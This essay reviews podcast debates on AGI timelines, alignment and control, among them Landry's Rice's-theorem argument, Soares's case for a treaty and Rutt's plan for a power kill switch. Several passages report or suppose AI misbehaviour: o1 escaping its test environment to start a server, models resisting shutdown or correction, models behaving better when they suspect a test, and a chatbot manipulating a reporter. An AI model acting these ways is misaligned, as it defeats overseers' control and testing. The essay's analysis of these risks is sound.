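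Bach thought people might still influence how such machines start out, and whether they want to include us in their world. His answer to the alignment problem was love. For that to work, a machine would have to value people for their own sake, because we might have little to offer it, and it would have to keep doing so as it changed itself. But this describes the result everyone wants without explaining how to get it. A model trained on everything people have written about love could imitate it very well, and Bach offered no test that would tell the difference. His theory also allows a machine to be very intelligent without being conscious, and it is hard to see how such a machine could love anyone. Even a machine that did love people might overrule them, as loving parents overrule their children.

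### Mitchell on testing

Mitchell was more interested in how anyone could tell what a language model understands. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 088* (30 March 2023), she described how a professor at the Wharton business school gave ChatGPT an exam question and said its answer deserved an A+. Mitchell gave ChatGPT the same problem in a different story, and it did badly.

Mitchell explained that exams for people rely on assumptions about people. If a student does well, examiners assume that the student would also do well on similar questions and can use the ideas outside the exam room. But a language model may have seen nearly the same question in its training data. Rutt had given GPT-3.5 a vocabulary test on which it got 38 of 45 questions right, which corresponds to an IQ of 119. Mitchell replied that vocabulary goes with general intelligence in humans, but nobody had shown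 that it does in machines. There was some reason to doubt that it does, because people can hold very little in working memory and so have to compress what they learn into general ideas. GPT-4 could take in about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, so it didn't have to do this.

Rutt suggested testing the work itself by having new lawyers and GPT write routine legal briefs for law professors to grade blind. OpenAI did something similar in 2025 with GDPval, in which experienced professionals compared models' work with people's work in 44 occupations. This is better than an exam, though it still tests separate assignments rather than a whole job.

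Mitchell was still making that distinction in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She recalled that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that AI would replace radiologists within about five years, and there is now a shortage of them. She also described an AI system that was good at answering questions about diagrams in scientific papers, even without seeing the diagrams, because something in the wording gave the answers away. But she admitted that she would never have dreamed that training on human language and images could take AI this far. When an AI solved the unit distance problem, a long-standing question in geometry, she called the combination of ideas creative, but she wondered whether success in mathematics would carry over to other fields any more than Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory did.

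Her suspicion that models rely on memory now has much less support, at least in mathematics, since a model can't memorise the proof of an open problem. Her warning about judging general ability from one kind of task has held up better. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that, within the company's own technical work, its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

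### Rutt, Soares and the keyhole

Rutt was somewhere in the middle. He was amazed by neural networks but thought they needed symbolic methods beside them. He had played at most 5,000 sessions of computer war games, across 200 or 300 titles, and could still pick up a new one quickly because he had learned general rules. A program such as AlphaGo needed millions of plays to learn a single game. He also pointed out that a language model stops learning after training and that any long-term memory has to be stored outside it. In 2023 he planned to build such a memory, along with a system for directing attention. By 2025 he was calling the ordinary software around a model "orchestration", and he thought it was improving faster than the models.

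Soares thought orchestration was a temporary crutch. He said start-ups had built specialised chatbots on early models, and then GPT-4 beat them at their own specialities. But he agreed with Rutt that transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, would probably not reach superintelligence alone. Rutt was fairly confident of this but not certain. Soares was cautious about the prediction because sceptics of language models had a poor record. Some had said a language model would never play chess above a rating of 1,000, but GPT-4 did. He also thought many of the theoretical objections no longer applied once models could write out long chains of reasoning. He expected that at least one new idea would be needed, which might come that year or take six years. If three were needed, they might take 18 years.

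Rutt still thought AGI might arrive quickly, because language models might design their own successor, a possibility he called the "keyhole". Transformers turned out to be able to write computer code and reason about scientific theories, though nobody designed them to do either. By his own informal tests, the best models in August 2025 reasoned about science as well as a middling doctoral student. He thought models at the next level, that of a junior professor, might even find a design that ran on those thousand cores.

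### How the predictions have fared

Language models have moved some way towards finding a new AI architecture themselves. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, double the 23% in March. But no lab seems to have published an architecture that an AI found and that clearly beats the transformer.

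Soares told Rutt that ChatGPT could do tasks that take a person 30 minutes but not 30 hours. A year later, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. His example has dated quickly, as he probably expected, since he called AI's weaknesses in 2025 transient.

Goertzel's argument that deep networks can't make big leaps has held up worst, because AI has produced mathematical results that go well beyond rearranging familiar patterns. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. In December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that many mathematicians had doubted could exist, according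 to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.

Goertzel could reply that these aren't the networks he criticised in 2022. They reason at length, run other software and write proofs that Lean, a symbolic program, can check. In 2019 he had predicted that combinations of neural networks and logic would be very big within three or four years, because progress in deep networks would be slowing. Progress didn't slow, and the networks use logic as a tool instead of sharing an Atomspace with it on equal terms. He was closer when he suggested, in the same episode, that an AI could generate interesting theorems, try to prove them, and learn from the proofs that worked. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, learned in much this way from millions of problems.

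He also predicted well which tasks wouldn't require AGI. In 2022 he expected that within a few years chatbots would fool an average person in a ten-minute conversation. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people who chatted for five minutes with both a human and GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73% of the time. He also suspected that narrow AI could learn to drive, and Waymo's driverless cars now carry paying passengers. No one has yet properly tested his claim that fooling an expert for two hours would take real AGI.

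The claim that language models can't become AGI does too. Language models have done better at the hardest intellectual work than most of these guests expected, but AGI also has to manage ordinary work, including physical work. Rutt and Goertzel liked a test suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. In 2022 Rutt believed no AI could even start on it.

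That is no longer true. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens in homes that weren't in their training data. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid robot had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. But a production line is much more predictable than a stranger's kitchen, and no public trial seems to have tested whether a robot can make coffee in one unfamiliar kitchen after another. Even passing the coffee test might not show that a robot has general intelligence. Goertzel warned that enough training data might let narrow AI master any single task, and a company could train its robot in thousands of kitchens to pass the test.

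## Can AGI be made safe, or must it be stopped?

Landry and Soares both wanted people to stop before building a machine more capable than themselves, but for different reasons. Landry told Rutt that no such machine can ever be safe. Soares said that nobody is close to knowing how to make one safe, and that companies are racing ahead anyway. Rutt shared much of their worry but doubted that companies and governments would ever agree to stop.

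### Landry and Rice's theorem

Landry relied on Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. The theorem concerns properties of what programs do, such as stopping on every input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. The theorem doesn't cover how a program is written. For example, the Open Logic Project points out that an algorithm can check whether a program has more than 22 lines.

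In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*, from a conversation on 14 March 2023, Landry compared an AI to a message from an alien civilisation. People would want to know that the message was safe before they read it, but there would be no general way to check. They could find out by reading it, just as they could find out about an AI by running it, but by then they would have taken the risk.

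Landry said that people would have to do five things to keep an AI safe: know its inputs, model how it works, predict its outputs, judge whether those outputs are safe, and block the ones that aren't. When he returned to the show for EP183 (4 April 2023), he claimed that nobody can do any of the five well enough to meet the sort of standard regulators set for aircraft.

Rutt replied that nobody can guarantee that a bridge is safe either. He said that no one designs a bridge to survive a 500-mile-an-hour wind, and that engineers reduce the risk until the bridge is safe enough to use. Landry answered that engineers have equations for this, and that their estimates get closer to the truth as they do more work. He compared AI to an infinite sum that never settles on a value. However hard people work, he said, they can't establish that an AI will be even 10% aligned for ten minutes.

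Rutt then suggested sending a language model a million prompts and studying the answers. If a million randomly chosen prompts produced no harmful answer, the true rate of harmful answers would probably be below about three in a million. That would be useful to know, but a system that answers a billion prompts a day could still give 3,000 harmful answers daily. Landry mostly agreed, but said that the statistics hold only while the inputs stay the same. People post a chatbot's answers on the web, and developers train the next model on them. The inputs gradually drift away from anything the testers tried, and the testers can't know in advance what to measure. This objection is better than the one from Rice's theorem, but it gives developers a reason to keep testing rather than to give up on tests.

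### What people can prove

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular program, especially one designed with the proof in mind.

Safety doesn't always require all five of Landry's conditions. For example, a heating controller could use a program too complex for anyone to follow to choose a temperature, then a final line of code to reduce any choice above 25°C to 25°C. If the program can reach the boiler only through that line, the controller will never set a temperature above 25°C. This can be proved quickly, without modeling the program or predicting its output.

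People can also prove properties of much larger programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs came to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). They establish that test programs built from the libraries won't crash or misuse memory. This holds for inputs under 64 MB and in a model of one type of chip running Linux (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026).

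However, a crash is easy to define. Nobody has an equally exact definition of acting in people's interests, so a proof checker would have nothing to check. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make a similar point about ordinary software in *The proof is in the spec*, arguing that a checked proof covers only the model and specification that someone wrote, and that writing the right specification becomes the hard part as proofs get easier to produce. Neural networks are also harder to reason about than ordinary code. A model that reads 32,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can receive about 10^160,000 different prompts. Proofs about ordinary code handle huge numbers of inputs by using the code's structure, but nobody has found a structure in large trained networks that would allow similar proofs about their aims.

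Landry needed more than Rice's theorem for his own conclusion, too. If nobody can know anything about what an AGI will do, they can't know that it will be harmful. Yet he told Rutt that AGI is guaranteed to work against human interests. His reason was a theory about how machines would evolve.

### Machines that don't need people

Landry sorted the dangers of AI into three categories. The first was instrumental convergence, in which an AI seeks power because power helps with almost any goal. The second was inequity, in which some people use AI to gain power over others. The third was substrate-needs convergence, his name for the idea that self-sustaining machines drift towards creating conditions that suit machines and kill living things.

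Landry thought that inequity would lead to substrate-needs convergence through "economic decoupling". Machines are taking over the physical labour and intelligence that people sell, and they have no use for human reproduction. In his account, people's economic value falls to zero over time, machines mainly supply other machines, and eventually even the owners lose control. He imagined an Elon Musk III who rules the United States but won't teach his son how the machines work, in case the son dethrones him.

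Rutt suggested a happier outcome, in which society owns the machines and people spend their time singing, dancing and playing the banjo. Landry reminded him of the textile workers of the early nineteenth century, who heard similar promises of leisure while the factory owners kept the profits. He also asked how anyone would know that an AI in charge of production wasn't quietly favouring itself. Rutt said people would have to watch it very carefully, and Landry replied that whoever did the watching would then have the power.

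The rest of the argument is about evolution. Machines wear out, and engineers replace the parts with ones that last longer or do more. Rutt imagined 10,000 early AGIs in 2050, only a few of which tend to expand and improve themselves. By 2100 those few will dominate, just as the cells alive today descend from cells that could reproduce. Landry agreed that this was his argument. It doesn't require the machines to want anything, and it would hold even if they were a tenth as smart as people.

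Machines need conditions that are bad for people. Chip factories have to keep out dust and moisture, and making machines takes temperatures from 500°C to well over 1,000°C. Living things need water and mild temperatures. Landry therefore expected machines to make the world deadly for people, much as people have made it deadly for other animals.

Rutt asked whether people could refuse to let AI redesign itself or run its own supply chains. Landry said this would work for a while, but there would be leaks. Each leak would make the machines slightly better at persisting, and competition would keep people from undoing the change. Over two or three generations, people might not notice what they had given up. He put the chance of catastrophe over the next thousand years at 99.99% or more.

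Rutt was not convinced about the environmental damage. He said that farming has done most of it so far, and that all the world's chip factories would probably fit into 100 square miles. Landry replied that pollution doesn't stay where the factory is. He added that if energy use keeps growing as it has for a thousand years, waste heat will make the Earth's surface hotter than the Sun's in less than 400 years. That estimate is too short, because it would take about 700 years even if energy use grew 3% a year, which is much faster than the thousand-year average.

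Rutt said that exponential growth stops when it has to. He proposed capping energy use at about 4,000 watts a person, roughly what people use in Portugal. Landry liked the idea but said that people would first have to get much better at making such choices together. The cap would prevent the overheating, but it would not prevent the displacement. The world now uses roughly 2,300 watts a person, so total use could still grow by about 70%, and machines could take an ever larger share of it.

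Landry's argument is weakest where he treats a danger as a certainty. For now, customers decide which machines get made, so selection favours machines that are useful to people, as farmers' choices favoured docile cattle. Selection could come to favour machines that harm people only if machines stopped needing customers. Leaks don't make disaster inevitable either. If the risk is 10% in the first century and halves in every century after that, the total never reaches 20%. Landry's best reason to expect the risk to stay high is competition, which is a serious problem but doesn't make disaster certain.

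### Soares on AI that nobody designed

The alien message comparison fits a language model better than it fits ordinary software because of how developers make language models, not because of Rice's theorem. Soares explained this in EP327 (15 October 2025), when Rutt interviewed him about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Engineers write and understand the program that slightly adjusts an enormous set of numbers for each piece of training data. After trillions of adjustments, the result is a machine that talks, but nobody understands why it does. Soares therefore says that developers grow AI instead of designing it.

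When ordinary software misbehaves, a programmer can look for the faulty line of code. In 2023 a Microsoft chatbot told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and tried to break up his marriage. Soares said that nobody could yet explain in detail what had happened inside the chatbot, although it was perhaps a hundred times smaller than the models of 2025.

Rutt thought Soares was underrating progress in interpreting neural networks. Researchers at Anthropic had found a pattern of activity in Claude that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they strengthened it, Claude brought up the bridge in every conversation. Soares replied that the share of the models that researchers understood had fallen from one part in a hundred to two in a thousand, because the models had grown much faster than the understanding. He had no measurements behind those figures, but finding one concept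 in a network is far from knowing what the network will try to do.

Soares also expected AI to want things, though not necessarily with any feeling. By wanting, he meant steering towards a result and finding another route when something blocks the first. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, defended its queen as if it wanted to keep it. Soares compared asking whether an AI really wants things to asking whether submarines swim, since they move through water whatever we call it. He argued that hard tasks require this kind of steering, so companies that train AI to do hard tasks will produce it.

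Rutt asked what was wrong with simply giving AI a goal, as engineers do with a self-driving car. Soares said that developers can train an AI to pursue a goal without making it care about that goal. Natural selection in effect trained humans to pass on their genes, but humans acquired tastes that usually had this result, including tastes for rich food and sex. Inventions such as Oreos and birth control then let them satisfy those tastes without passing on their genes. An AI might likewise acquire tastes that fit its makers' goal during training but conflict with it once the AI has more options. It would also have a reason to resist correction or shutdown, since either could stop it from satisfying its tastes.

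The analogy is imperfect because natural selection can't look ahead, while developers can test a model in new situations and correct it before release. But they can't safely give it a real chance to take over, which is the situation that most worried Soares.

Rutt suspected that models that resist shutdown merely echo human writing, but Soares was not persuaded. He described a doctor who gives a patient one millilitre of epinephrine and writes down what happens. The doctor only has to watch, but a model that predicts the next words of the note has to know what epinephrine does and whether a millilitre is a lot. This is good reason to think that a model trained on human text can surpass the people who wrote it, but it doesn't show that the model wants anything. That may not matter much for safety, since a model could copy itself to another computer merely because characters in novels do so.

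Soares's own example was a hacking test in which the server that OpenAI's o1 model was meant to attack wasn't running. The model got out of the test environment, started the server from outside and made it output the data. It was still working on the task the testers had set, so this is better evidence of persistence than of disloyalty.

By 2026, some models said they suspected they were being tested. A model that suspects this may behave better than usual, which is also a problem for Rutt's million prompts.

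### Orchestration and automated research

Rutt thought orchestration might also make language models safer. Orchestration software can check a model's answers or have a second model review them. He asked whether the model's own goals matter if people write the goals into that software, in code they can read.

Soares thought it would matter more and more, because companies were working hard to build AI that takes the initiative. He said nobody would get a cure for ageing from current models "plus a bunch of bureaucracy". Rutt conceded part of this but pointed out that most corporate work is structured anyway.

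Rutt is right that orchestration can make a model safe in cases like the heating controller, where people can state the bad outcome as a rule and the model can act only through the software. A limit on payments is another such case. But there is no simple rule for checking whether a new drug or a long piece of code is safe, and those are the things people most want from advanced AI. Rutt also mentioned that AI was already writing much of the orchestration.

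He also wondered whether a fairly modest AI could solve the alignment problem before anyone built a superintelligence. AlphaFold had predicted how proteins fold, a problem many people once thought even a superintelligence might not solve. Soares replied that AlphaFold had learned from many known protein structures, whereas nobody has even one solution to the alignment problem to train an AI on, and people could easily believe a wrong one. An AI able to find a solution would have to be very capable, and it would spend its time thinking about the aims of AIs. It might then realise that its own aims differ from ours and that it would do better to align the next AI with itself.

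Rutt called this "a little bit of sleight of hand", because Soares had assumed that a lesser AI would have aims of its own to discover. Soares said that he wasn't thinking of anything much like current language models, so Rutt's idea could still work on a smaller scale. Today's models can help with parts of alignment research where people can check the results, such as finding holes in a monitoring system. But they can't take over the whole problem this way, because nobody can yet say exactly what a correct solution would look like.

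### A treaty or a power switch

Landry's remedy was not to start building AGI. In the longer term he wanted to separate business from government, as many countries separate church and state, so that profit would no longer drive such decisions. Rutt compared humanity to 12-year-olds who have found their grandfather's machine gun in the attic, and he didn't think people would grow up by 2028. He had just signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. His unusual reason for signing was that he hoped open-source models would catch up during the pause.

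Soares wanted an international treaty. An international body would track specialised AI chips and make sure nobody used them for larger training runs. Existing models could keep running, though countries might agree to go back a step, as they did with warships after the First World War. Anyone with more than about eight H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) in one place would have to show what they were doing with them. Eight H100s cost over $100,000, so few hobbyists would be affected. The treaty would also ban much of the research into AI smarter than people, including ways to run it on far less hardware. Without that ban, monitoring the chips would be useless if Rutt and Goertzel were right that AGI might need only a thousand ordinary processor cores.

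Rutt said that many Americans would call this tyranny. He knew people with $100,000 worth of guns who didn't want the government telling them what they could own. Soares said that governments already stop people from enriching uranium at home, and few would call that tyranny. He also recalled that the physicist Leo Szilard had persuaded colleagues to keep quiet about nuclear chain reactions so that Hitler wouldn't learn of them. Rutt replied that the Americans had the bomb within a few years anyway. Uranium is a more helpful precedent for controlling chips, which are expensive and come from few factories, than for controlling ideas, which anyone can copy.

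Soares countered Rutt's bridge analogy with one of his own. He said that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%, and that the authorities would close any bridge with a 25% chance of collapse. Rutt agreed that they would probably put the builder in jail.

Rutt still thought the treaty was a mistake because multipolar traps would almost certainly defeat it and the campaign would distract people from nearer dangers. Soares replied that politicians who realise how powerful AI could become start to worry about the nearer dangers too. California's SB 53 partly supports this, since it covers both help with biological weapons and models that escape their developers' control. Soares also thought that people who favour a ban should say so before offering a second choice.

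Rutt's alternative was a "priesthood of the power supply". In 2023 he had joked to Landry about founding a religion that taught people to fear electrons, and Landry had agreed that switching off the electricity would work in the short term. Now Rutt proposed that priests supervise every facility able to generate a megawatt or more, and the power going into any site with more than eight H100s. If they thought someone was doing something dangerous, they could use cryptographic codes to cut the data centres' connections or, if that failed, shut down the power in the region or across the world. Rutt thought companies and governments might accept the plan because AI could keep advancing in the meantime. He admitted that it would be almost as hard to agree on as a ban, and Soares thought it even less likely to work.

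The main advantage of Rutt's plan is that nobody has to give up the benefits of AI in advance. But it needs much of the same monitoring as the treaty, because the priests would have to know where the chips were. They would also have to supervise most of the world's power stations, and even single wind turbines, many of which can generate more than a megawatt. China and the United States would each have to let outsiders switch off its electricity, and each would suspect the other of hiding a generator. Countries would be most tempted to cheat when one of them was about to win the race, which is when the priests might need to act. The priests would also be human, and Rutt argued in 2009 that a smart enough computer could talk people into doing what it wanted.
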